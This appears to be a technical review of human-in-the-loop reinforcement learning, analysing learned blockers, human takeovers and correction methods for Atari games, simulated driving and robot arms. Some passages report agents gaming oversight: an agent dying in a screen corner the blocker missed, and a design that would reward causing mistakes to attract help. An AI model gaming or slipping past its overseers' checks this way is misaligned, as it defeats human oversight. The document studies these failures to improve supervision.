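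An earlier blocker for Road Runner had failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, a position the blocker didn't classify as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate to a twentieth. An agent that benefits from getting past a blocker will keep searching for ways past it, so people have to keep checking a learned blocker after it takes over.

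Agents that received large penalties for catastrophic actions but could still carry them out never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this probably happened because the agent stopped trying the bad action, and later updates then gradually erased what it had learned about it. A gate should therefore stay in place even when the agent seems safe.

Saunders and colleagues also calculated the human time this takes. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 showed a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from. The total was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one frame in 100,000 showed a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Training a blocker therefore takes much less human time early on, while the agent still makes plenty of mistakes.

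### UniIntervene: stepping in when progress stalls

In *UniIntervene* (June 2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues applied a learned gate to a physical robot arm. They were concerned less with accidents than with wasted time, such as when the arm keeps pressing a memory module against the edge of its slot. People who supervise robots spend much of their effort dealing with such moments.

The gate relies on a network that estimates progress $V$ from camera images, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. The network learns this beforehand from recorded successes and failures. The gate then scores how far progress over the last eight steps has fallen short of an expected 0.005 per step:

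$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\big[\,0.005 - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\,\big]$$

The score is 0.020 if $V$ has been stuck at 0.3, and −0.060 if $V$ has just risen to 0.3 at 0.02 per step. Because the sum covers eight steps, a brief setback while the gripper adjusts its hold doesn't necessarily trigger the gate.

When a network predicts that the score is too high, the program searches a memory of 120 to 240 short segments from earlier attempts for the one whose starting situation is most like the current one. Each segment ends in a state where the task was going well. A recovery policy, cloned from recordings, moves the arm towards the chosen segment's final state for eight steps. Then the gate checks progress again.

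Deng and colleagues tested this on five tasks with one robot arm: grasping an eggplant among other objects, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They added it to HIL-SERL, a method described in a later section, in which people perform all the takeovers. Average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. The success rates come from only 20 test attempts per task, so the reduction in human control is the stronger result. Towel folding still needed a person for 24 per cent of steps.

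Deng and colleagues note that a poor progress estimate makes the gate act too early or too late, and that the memory may not cover a new type of failure. Their gate also stays fixed while the agent changes during training.

### UniIntervene++: giving control back as the agent improves

In October, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed trigger with a scheduler that keeps learning alongside the agent. The scheduler chooses among three controllers: the agent's own policy, a controller that steers the gripper back to a successful demonstration, and CodePolicy, a task-specific program that combines movements and gripper commands using the estimated positions of objects. The chosen controller runs until it finishes or runs out of time, and then the scheduler chooses again. The scheduler learns a Q-value for each choice from the task's reward, minus penalties for using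 either controller other than the agent's policy and for taking a long time.

A scheduler like this could start choosing only the reliable helpers early on and never detect that the agent has improved. To prevent this, the program regularly reserves a stretch of steps for the agent alone. The agent passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, or if it completes the task. Several passes in a row lengthen the next stretch, while straying or a safety stop shortens it.

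The five tasks were moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. AutoSERL, one of the methods in the comparison, automates recovery using a single demonstration.

| Method | Average success (%) | Steps under human control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67 | 54.03 |
| AutoSERL | 73.67 | 14.29 |
| UniIntervene | 83.67 | 18.84 |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67 | 0.77 |

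On the ring task, the agent's share of control grew from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88 per cent. Choosing among the same controllers with fixed probabilities gave 75 per cent success, so learning when to use each one helped. But the controllers themselves mattered more, as removing CodePolicy reduced success to zero on both tasks tested. When the gripper closed without catching the ring, for instance, AutoSERL kept following the demonstrated path, whereas CodePolicy's explicit commands let UniIntervene++ open the gripper and try again.

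The figure of 0.77 per cent therefore understates how much help the agent needed. People and automatic helpers together controlled 56 per cent of the training steps, and the figure leaves out the work of preparing a program like CodePolicy for each task. It also leaves out the attention required from people. A person steered for about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training on the ring task, but Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety measure throughout, so someone had to be ready to stop the robot, mostly early on, when the agent was most likely to do something unsafe.

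### Setting up the controls and the session

The input device should match the task's actions. A keyboard is adequate for Lunar Lander, where each thruster is on or off. For driving, a key usually gives full steering or none, so a steering wheel or an analogue stick gives better data. Both UniIntervene systems used a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the arm.

Taking over should require a separate button, because a centred stick could otherwise mean either "steer straight" or "I'm not steering". Reddy and colleagues had this problem in Lunar Lander and added a key for deliberately doing nothing. The car will also straighten suddenly if the person takes over with a centred stick while the agent is steering 15 degrees left in a bend. A motorised wheel that follows the agent's steering prevents this. With a gamepad, the program can raise $I_t$ from 0 to 1 over a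 fraction of a second.

A supervised simulation should run no faster than real time, and slower if people react too late. Hoque and colleagues paused theirs until the person pressed a key, which also kept accidental "do nothing" actions out of the data. But a gate tested with these pauses may still fail at full speed. Updating the networks can make the controls lag. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by updating only between attempts, while Goecks and colleagues ran the updates in parallel so that a correction could affect their drone's behaviour almost immediately.

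The supervisor needs smooth video and a clear sign of who has control. Goecks and colleagues showed the video at about 35 frames a second, while the agent acted only 10.5 times a second. If the supervisor can see a hazard that is missing from the agent's state, the designer should add it to the state. Otherwise the agent can't learn when to brake for it.

None of these experiments measured how long a supervisor stays reliable. Reddy and colleagues' participants played for at most 10 minutes in each condition, and Goecks and colleagues' longest condition lasted up to 16 minutes. Blocks of 10 to 15 minutes with breaks are a cautious starting point, and they should be shorter if supervisors become slower to take over during a session. Agents that vary their behaviour at random can tire people sooner, as a later section explains.

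## Learning from takeovers alongside a driving reward

After a takeover, a program can learn from what the person chose to do and from the reward, which measures how well the person's driving turned out. Putting the person's steps into the replay buffer lets the program learn from the reward. Two systems for simulated driving, Hug-DRL and iDDQN, also learn directly from the person's choices. Hug-DRL trains its actor to copy them, while iDDQN has no actor and instead changes how its critic learns.

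### Why updating the critic is not enough

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, built Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning) on TD3, a standard actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates so it overrates actions less often. A person who turns the wheel gets full control of the steering, and each entry in the buffer records whether the person or the agent was steering.

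Some earlier methods update only the critic from the steps where the person is driving. The critic then learns the value of the person's action, but the actor adjusts its steering according to how the critic's estimate changes around the actor's own action, which can be far from the person's.

Suppose there is a pothole in the car's lane. The actor steers 5 degrees right, passing close to the verge, and this action has a value of 6. Driving straight over the pothole has a value of 4. A person takes over and steers 5 degrees left, and the critic learns that this has a value of 6.5. The actor still doesn't change, because steering slightly less to the right would bring the car closer to the pothole and lower the value. The actor is stuck at a *local optimum*, an action that is better than its neighbours but not the best available.

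Wu and colleagues argue that this problem rarely matters when an agent starts from scratch, because the critic's estimates are still changing everywhere. It arises mainly when people try to improve a policy that has already settled.

### An imitation term with an adaptive weight

Hug-DRL therefore adds a behaviour-cloning term to the actor's loss:

$$L(\theta) = -Q(s,\pi_\theta(s)) + I\,\omega\,\big[a - \pi_\theta(s)\big]^2$$

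Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the actor's steering angle, $a$ is the angle stored in the buffer, and $I$ is 1 if a person chose that angle and 0 otherwise. The first part of the loss favours actions with a high value. The second pulls the actor towards the person's action, even if the actions in between have lower values.

The weight $\omega$ determines how strong this pull is. Earlier methods used a fixed weight, so the actor copied a clumsy swerve as eagerly as a good one. Hug-DRL calculates the weight for each step from the critic's estimates:

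$$\omega = \lambda^k\,\big(\max\big[\exp\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))\big),\,1\big] - 1\big)$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of the current training attempt and $\lambda$ is slightly less than 1. At the pothole, the person's action is worth 0.5 more than the actor's, so the weight before fading is exp(0.5) − 1 = 0.65. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the weight would fall to 0.24 after 100 attempts and 0.004 after 500. If the critic rates the person's action no higher than the actor's, the weight is zero and the actor does not learn from the person's action.

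The weight also grows if the actor's own choice gets worse. If the actor drifted towards driving over the pothole, the person's advantage would rise to 2.5 and the weight, before fading, to 11.2.

This scheme is weak because it relies on the critic to rate good help highly. An untrained critic might rate the person's action below the actor's, and then the actor learns nothing from the person until further updates correct the estimate. The fading is also a weakness, because a person who corrects a rare mistake late in training has little direct effect on the actor.

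### What people did in the Hug-DRL experiments

Forty participants aged 21 to 34 used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and three monitors. The car had to overtake three slower vehicles on a two-lane road, and in some attempts two pedestrians crossed. The agent received a 45-by-80-pixel image of the scene, with the objects already sorted into categories, and controlled only the steering. The reward penalised getting close to the roadside or the vehicle in front, jerky steering, and crashes.

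People took over by turning the wheel more than 5 degrees. The agent regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. This is convenient after a quick correction but awkward in a long bend, where a driver may hold the wheel steady.

In the main experiment, ten licensed drivers practised for 30 minutes and then supervised three methods, Hug-DRL, HI-RL and IA-RL, without knowing which was which. HI-RL changes only the critic, and IA-RL adds an imitation term with a fixed weight. A fourth method, plain TD3, trained ten times without a person. All four methods started from a policy trained by supervised learning. Training lasted 500 attempts, and the drivers could watch and intervene in 30 out of every 100.

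The table combines these results with those of two further experiments, one on fine-tuning (training a competent agent further) and one on new driving scenarios.

| Method | Mean reward in training | Mean steps per attempt | Mean reward after fine-tuning | Success in new scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | −0.649 | 93.1 | 0.92 | 100 |
| IA-RL | −0.954 | 83.2 | 0.76 | 65.3 |
| HI-RL | −0.813 | 75.8 | 0.19 | 76.9 |
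| Plain TD3 | −1.139 | 44.3 | – | 84.6 |

Hug-DRL earned the most reward in training, and its attempts lasted the longest. It needed only 171 attempts to reach the reward that IA-RL had at the end of training. Of the other two human-guided methods, HI-RL earned more reward, but IA-RL's attempts lasted longer.

These training figures include steps on which people were driving. A person who prevents a crash lengthens the attempt even if the agent learns nothing from it, so the comparison with plain TD3 exaggerates what the agents had learned. Comparing the three human-guided methods with each other is fairer, but it may not isolate the effect of the adaptive weight, because Wu and colleagues describe IA-RL and HI-RL as penalising the agent for takeovers but list Hug-DRL as having no such penalty in this experiment.

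A separate test with five people examined the supervised start, in which the agent learned by copying before reinforcement learning began. Without it, Hug-DRL's attempts lasted 84.8 steps on average instead of 93.1, so part of the final performance came from this stage.

### What remained after people stopped helping

The fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem of counting people's own driving. Fifteen new participants each practised for ten minutes, then supervised agents that started from a policy already trained with TD3. They could intervene in the first ten attempts, and the agents then drove another 20 alone.

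While people were helping, the three methods earned almost the same reward, between 1.02 and 1.06. After people stopped, HI-RL's reward fell to 0.19, while Hug-DRL earned 0.92 and IA-RL 0.76. HI-RL is the only one of the three that doesn't train the actor on people's actions, so this result is good evidence for the explanation of why the critic and actor diverge.

The evidence for the *adaptive* weight is weaker, because the gap of 0.16 between the means of Hug-DRL and IA-RL is much smaller than their standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.50. Wu and colleagues plausibly suggest that a fixed weight is hard to set when there are few attempts to learn from.

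The researchers then tested trained policies in five scenarios that were absent from training. One was an empty road, and the others changed the positions and speeds of the traffic or added motorcycles and buses. Hug-DRL completed every run. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 73.1 per cent of runs, and DAgger and plain TD3 each succeeded in 84.6 per cent.

Surprisingly, IA-RL and HI-RL did worse than TD3, which had no human help after its supervised start. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor human actions, which disturbed the training data and made the policies less robust. If so, a method that uses takeovers badly can be worse than one that doesn't use them, even if it looks better during training.

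However, the success rates match whole numbers of successes out of 26 runs, with 22 for TD3 and 17 for IA-RL. If each method had 26 runs, Hug-DRL's perfect score would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11 per cent, and its lead of four runs over TD3 could easily be due to chance.

### Does constant supervision help?

The ten drivers from the main experiment later trained another Hug-DRL agent, watching all 500 attempts. They controlled 25 per cent of the steps, compared with 14.9 per cent when they had watched only 30 attempts in every 100. The agents improved earlier with constant supervision, but the final rewards were about the same in the example that Wu and colleagues show.

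When the agent trained without human guidance, its mean reward was −0.26 under constant supervision and −0.42 under intermittent supervision. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), but with ten people that is weak evidence that the two are equal. The comparison is also uneven because people under constant supervision intervened mostly in the first half of training, so the unguided attempts came largely from later, when the agent was better. Under intermittent supervision, the unguided attempts were spread over the whole of training.

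Participants also rated their workload as lower under intermittent supervision. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a later paper on driving, still describes the demands of continuous oversight as an obstacle to large-scale use. Short, planned periods of supervision therefore seem a sensible default in a simulator, where a crash during the unwatched attempts does no damage, but they would not protect a real car.

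### Does the driver's skill matter?

Wu and colleagues conclude that Hug-DRL does not require people to have special proficiency, experience or qualifications. They compared the ten practised drivers with ten others who had not practised in the simulator. Both groups could intervene throughout training.

| Part of training | Mean reward, practised | Mean reward, unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | −0.03 | −0.46 |
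| Without human guidance | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Overall | −0.21 | −0.48 |

The claim that skill doesn't matter rests on a p-value of 0.11 for the overall difference. If practice had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 11 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for ruling out chance, but it is not evidence that the groups were equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

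The published averages give a stronger reason to doubt the claim. The group means differed by 0.27, while the standard deviations were only 0.14 for the practised group and 0.17 for the unpractised one. With ten people in each group, a standard t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.001, far below the 0.11 that Wu and colleagues report. They describe their test as a within-group comparison, although the two groups consisted of different people.

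The data therefore suggest that skill matters quite a lot, but they don't show which kind. The practised group had practised for at least an hour and had already trained several agents. They also all had driving licences, but only half of the unpractised group did. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without a licence, but with only five people in each group, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

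Their explanation for the supposed lack of a difference supports a more modest claim, that help from untrained people may well be better than none. TD3 explores by adding random noise to its steering, so it mostly tries actions close to what it already does. Even a clumsy human driver can take the car somewhere more useful. Half an hour of practice before the first session still looks worthwhile.

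### Replaying good guidance more often

A few minutes of human driving can get lost in a buffer full of the agent's own steps. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, addressed this with a method called PHIL. It builds on prioritised replay, which DQfD also used. For human steps, PHIL adds a term for how much better the person's action was:

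$$p = |\delta| + \varepsilon + \exp\big(Q(s,a^{\text{human}}) - Q(s,\pi(s))\big)$$

Here $p$ is the step's priority, $\delta$ is the error in the critic's last estimate for it and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that gives every step some chance of being replayed. With an error of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.5, a human step has a priority of about 1.85, compared with 0.2 for one of the agent's own steps with the same error. If the human action is instead worth 2 less than the agent's, the priority is about 0.34. PHIL therefore still replays bad guidance fairly often, and its actor copies that guidance with a fixed weight, whereas Hug-DRL's weight would be zero.

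PHIL also subtracts 10 from the reward at the first step of each takeover, the same penalty as for a collision. Later steps carry no penalty because the person is driving by then.

Wu and colleagues tested PHIL on two tasks in the driving simulator CARLA: turning left into traffic that doesn't give way, and steering through a dense motorway queue. They replaced the person with a model trained on human driving so that every method received guidance from the same source. PHIL matched the best final result of the other methods in fewer than 50 attempts on the left turn and in 220 in the queue. The error term sped up early learning, while the advantage term improved the final policy, probably because the critic needs time to learn to evaluate people's actions.

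The researchers also replaced a third of the guidance with random actions. The distance that PHIL's policies drove before a crash hardly changed, while the distance for TD3 with a fixed imitation term fell by 2.1 per cent. But most policies were already close to the longest possible distance, about 21 metres on the left turn, which left little room for differences. In a modified version of the queue, PHIL drove less far than the method with the fixed term, averaging 77.3 metres against 78.4.

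Later work has kept the idea of judging each piece of guidance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied it to lane-change decisions in *Human-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a learning objective that raises the value of the person's choices above those of an undertrained agent. *BEE* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes SiLRI, a method that sets the balance between reward and imitation separately for each state. PHIL is still used as a baseline, for example in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026).

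### Blending two values: iDDQN

*Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025) avoided the conflict between actor and critic by using a method without an actor. Its agent, iDDQN, chooses among 33 steering angles between 32 degrees left and 32 degrees right, and normally takes the one with the highest Q-value. During a takeover, the car carries out the person's action, but the program also stores the action the agent would have taken.

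The program then blends the values of the two actions:

$$Q_{\text{blend}} = w\,Q(s,a^{\text{human}}) + (1-w)\,Q(s,a^{\text{agent}})$$

Each value is the lower of the estimates from two networks. The program compares the blend with the usual temporal-difference target and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. With $w = 1$, this is an ordinary update of the value of the person's action. In the best version, $w$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 80,000 steps.

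Sygkounas and colleagues attribute the poor training results with equal weighting, $w = 0.5$, to conflicts between the human's and the agent's input. The following example shows how such a conflict might do harm. Suppose an animal is crossing the road. The agent would drive straight on, an action with an estimated value of 2, but the person steers left, which has an estimated value of 4. The car misses the animal, and the target is 7.

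With $w = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the value of steering left rises by 0.3 to 4.3, and the value of driving straight on stays at 2. With $w = 0.5$, the blend is 3 and the error is 4. Half of this error goes to each action, so the person's decision to steer left raises both values by 0.2, including the value of driving straight on into the animal they were avoiding.

A falling weight has the same flaw for part of the training and a worse one near the end, when the agent's rejected action gets nearly all the credit for the person's action. This probably does less harm if the agent has learned by then to choose what the person would, because the two actions are the same.

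Sygkounas and colleagues set the human value to 0 on steps without a takeover. If $w = 1$ also applied to those steps, the blend would always be 0 there and the agent could learn nothing from its own driving, so the weight should apply only to takeovers.

### Results in AirSim

The researchers used AirSim, a realistic simulator, and trained the agent in a residential area with changing light and animals crossing the road. The car drove at 32 to 40 km/h and could not brake. It earned up to 1 per step for staying near the middle of the road, minus a penalty for uneven steering, and −1 for a crash. An attempt ended when the car crashed or when it succeeded by earning a total reward above 1,000. The researchers then ran the trained policies 100 times on a coastal road not used in training.

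| Method | Mean reward, training environment | Mean reward, unseen environment |
|---|---|---|
| iDDQN, falling weight | 858.9 | 235.5 |
| iDDQN, $w = 1$ | 812.2 | 156.9 |
| iDDQN, $w = 0.5$ | 694.9 | 82.2 |
| No human input | 762.0 | 78.1 |
| DQfD | 784.4 | 138.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 109.8 | 35.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.1 | 19.1 |

In the training environment, the falling weight raised the reward by 13 per cent over the agent without human input. On the coastal road it tripled the reward to an average of 235, but success there required more than 1,000, so most runs must have ended in a crash. Human input delayed the crashes but did not make the car safe on a new road.

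The training results are also uncertain. Because takeovers require human time, Sygkounas and colleagues trained each version with takeovers only twice, using different random seeds, compared with five times for each baseline. The falling weight scored 47 points higher than $w = 1$, but the standard deviations were 130 and 165, so two more runs could reverse the order.

Takeovers happened every 20,000 steps, five times in all, whether or not the car was in danger. This makes the human effort easy to control, but the experiment can't show whether people are good at choosing *when* to intervene, which is a large part of what a supervisor normally contributes. Doubling the frequency of takeovers with $w = 1$ improved early performance, but not in proportion to the extra effort.

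### Estimating the path not taken

Sygkounas and colleagues also built an evaluation module that uses the recorded data to estimate what the agent would have done without the takeover. One network predicts the next image and reward from the current state and an action, and another estimates whether the car has crashed. From the moment of a takeover, the module predicts four steps of the agent's own driving and compares their total reward with the reward the car received under human control.

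In one example, the person's driving earned 2.22 and the module predicted 2.04 for the agent, so the takeover appears to have helped. Sygkounas and colleagues report that the module agreed with the human interventions in 94.2 per cent of cases.

The module could help to find takeovers that were unnecessary or harmful, but its result for a single close case is unreliable. Its average error in predicting the reward was 0.06 per step in the training environment. Over four steps, errors of this size in the same direction would add up to 0.24, more than the difference of 0.18 in the example. On the coastal road, the average error was twice as large, and the crash network's accuracy fell from 93 to 83 per cent. Four steps are also too few to reveal a mistake that leads to a crash later.

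The agreement rate doesn't prove that the module is right, because the person and the module can both be wrong about what the agent would have done. If the simulator can save and restore its state, researchers can check more directly by returning to the moment of the takeover, letting the agent continue without help and seeing whether it crashes.

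## Learning from takeovers on robots that only know success or failure

The driving simulators in the previous section calculated a reward at every step from measurements such as the car's position and steering. Writing such a reward is much harder for a robot arm that works from camera images, so researchers often use a *sparse reward*, which depends only on whether the attempt succeeded.

If random movements push a peg into a hole once in 10,000 attempts of ten seconds each, the first success takes about 28 hours on average. Until then, every reward in the replay buffer is 0, so the critic cannot learn which actions are better. Demonstrations supply some successes, and a takeover adds a path from the robot's own mistake to a success. Temporal-difference updates can then carry the value of that success back along the path.

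Suppose a robot jams a peg against the rim of a hole, and a person then pulls the peg free and pushes it in. Four recent methods treat these steps differently. RLIF penalises the jam, HIL-SERL stores the person's steps twice, RECAP labels those steps as good examples, and Q-OIL gives them a bonus.

### A penalty for needing help: RLIF

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used nothing but the timing of takeovers as the reward:

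$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The jam gets a reward of −1, and the person's two steps get 0 even though they complete the task. RLPD, which draws half of each batch from earlier data, then trains the agent to make takeovers rare.

RLIF is based on the idea that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. An agent that copied the driver would learn to brake late. Under RLIF, the −1 reward for a takeover lowers the value of the steps that led to the emergency, so the agent learns to avoid such emergencies. The supervisor also has to take over when the robot stalls, because a robot that stands still without a takeover earns 0, the highest possible return.

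RLIF's guarantee separates how well people judge from how well they act. It assumes that a person usually takes over when their own action would be better than the agent's by more than a tolerance $\delta$, and seldom otherwise. The person judges this by the values of a reference policy, which may be much better than their own control of the robot. Let $V^*$ be the best possible return, $V^{\text{ref}}$ the return of the reference policy and $V^{\text{person}}$ the return of the person's own actions. A policy that avoids takeovers as well as possible then has a return $V$ that satisfies

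$$V^* - V \le \min\big(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{person}}\big) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the larger of the rates at which the policy's action differs from the person's and from the reference policy's. The corresponding bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with $V^* - V^{\text{person}}$.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the best return is 10, the reference policy earns 9 and the person earns 6. If $\delta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the last term is 1. RLIF's policy then falls at most 2 short of the best return, while DAgger's may fall 5 short. Using the same $\epsilon$ for both slightly favours RLIF, because DAgger's definition of $\epsilon$ counts only disagreements with the person.

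The researchers tested RLIF on simulated robots, using programs as supervisors. The table shows the results for the weakest supervisor on each task, on a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
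| Walking on two legs, about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping on one leg, about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

Weak corrections hardly reduced RLIF's performance on the last two tasks as long as the supervisor took over at the right moments. RLIF's supervisor chose those moments using a separate estimate of action values, while HG-DAgger's supervisor took over when its action differed enough from the agent's. Part of RLIF's lead therefore comes from better information about when to intervene, and the lead shrank or vanished when takeovers were random. RLIF also did worse when the value estimate was less accurate.

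A real robot arm supervised by a human operator then learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 1.5 millimetres of clearance, with 100 per cent success. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success. This suggests that people can time their takeovers well enough, at least when one trained operator watches a short task.

### Corrections in both buffers: HIL-SERL

Luo's next system kept a reward for completing the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, called it HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). Training works as follows:

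1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to record roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns to tell them apart, and its output becomes the reward.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over when necessary. The robot's own steps go into an online buffer, and the person's steps go into both buffers.
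4. Meanwhile, RLPD draws half of each batch from each buffer and updates the agent.

Storing corrections twice means they are sampled more often. Suppose there are 2,000 steps from demonstrations, 9,000 from the robot's own actions and 1,000 from takeovers. A batch of 256 drawn evenly from all of them would contain about 21 takeover steps, whereas HIL-SERL's batches contain about 55. The actor shifts towards the actions in these steps only when the critic has learned that they lead to success, so a clumsy correction does less harm than it would in behaviour cloning, which copies actions directly.

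The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues found it best to make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task, because this makes the critic overestimate values early in training. This is probably because the states before such takeovers appear to lead reliably to success, although the robot can't yet succeed from them by itself.

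The table shows some of the tasks. Each success rate comes from 100 test attempts. The imitation results are for HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers, except for flipping, where the comparison policy cloned 200 demonstrations.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, imitation (%) | Success, HIL-SERL (%) | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
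|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 | 29 | 100 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 100 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41 | 100 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79 | 100 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 100 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 100 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Across all the tasks, imitation had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent and HIL-SERL 100 per cent. The robots trained with HIL-SERL also worked faster, because discounting makes an early success worth more. For the memory module, with $\gamma = 0.97$ and ten steps a second, success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 at the start of the attempt, compared with 0.08 for success after 8.3 seconds. Imitation does not reward speed, so it also copies people's hesitations.

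Further tests on three of the tasks support the case for takeovers. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts at the memory module and in none at the dashboard. Flipping succeeded every time without takeovers, but that movement is too quick for a person to correct usefully.

These are strong results for narrow tasks. The memory module's starting position varied by only 4 centimetres in each horizontal direction, and the robot had to learn each task from scratch. Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in cluttered or unfamiliar surroundings.

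### Corrections as labelled examples: $\pi^*_{0.6}$

The company Physical Intelligence used takeovers to improve a much larger policy. The policy, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), is a *vision-language-action model*, a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In each round of the training method, RECAP, robots attempt the task, experts take over in some attempts, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. RECAP then retrains the model on everything collected so far.

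In RECAP, each step gives a reward of −1 and a failure adds a large penalty, so in a successful attempt the return is minus the number of steps left. A value network learns to predict this return from the images. RECAP then calculates the advantage, which is how much better or worse a stretch of 50 steps (one second) went than predicted. If the prediction changes from −400 to −320, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot jams something and the prediction instead falls from −400 to −420, the advantage is −70.

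Steps with a high enough advantage get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". The threshold usually makes about 40 per cent of the robot's own steps positive. The model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is running, the program always supplies the label "positive" so that the model produces the better behaviour.

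Human corrections are labelled positive whatever the value network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. This labelling avoids the problem in Hug-DRL, where an untrained critic can reject good help, but it doesn't protect against poor help. They also note that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that corrections mostly fix large mistakes, while the robot's own practice improves details such as speed.

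After practice on the robots, the model made more than twice as many espressos per hour, and folded more than twice as many varied garments per hour, as the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. Its failure rate was also roughly half as high. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The espresso data included 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections.

The experiments don't show how much of this improvement came from the corrections. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of practice without takeovers raised the number of garments folded per hour by 50 per cent. In another test, a robot trained with RECAP folded a shirt with its collar facing up in 97 per cent of attempts. The main text presents this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, so this result doesn't isolate their effect either.

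### A bonus that stays with the correction: Q-OIL

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) treats takeovers as hints about where to explore. Their own study of how people intervene, covered in a later section, found that corrections were often far from ideal. Q-OIL therefore adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward for each step under human control, so that the agent tries similar actions and finds out whether they work.

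It uses two critics with different training targets:

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \qquad\qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

As in Hug-DRL, $I$ is 1 for a person's action and 0 for the agent's. The *task critic* learns without the bonus. The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic. The actor learns from the optimistic critic, with a weak cloning term that pulls it towards people's actions.

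The peg example shows why one critic isn't enough. Suppose success is worth 1, the bonus is 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent has learned to repeat the person's two corrections. Inserting the peg straight away would be worth 1 under every critic.

| Step | Task critic | Optimistic critic | Single critic with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent jams the peg | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1.28 = 1.15 |
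| 2. The person pulls it free | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28 |
| 3. The person inserts it | 1.00 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.20 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.20 |

The single critic passes both bonuses back to the first step. It values the jam at 1.15, more than inserting the peg correctly, so the agent would learn to make the mistake that brings help. With two critics, the person's steps still get high values, but the jam gets only 0.81.

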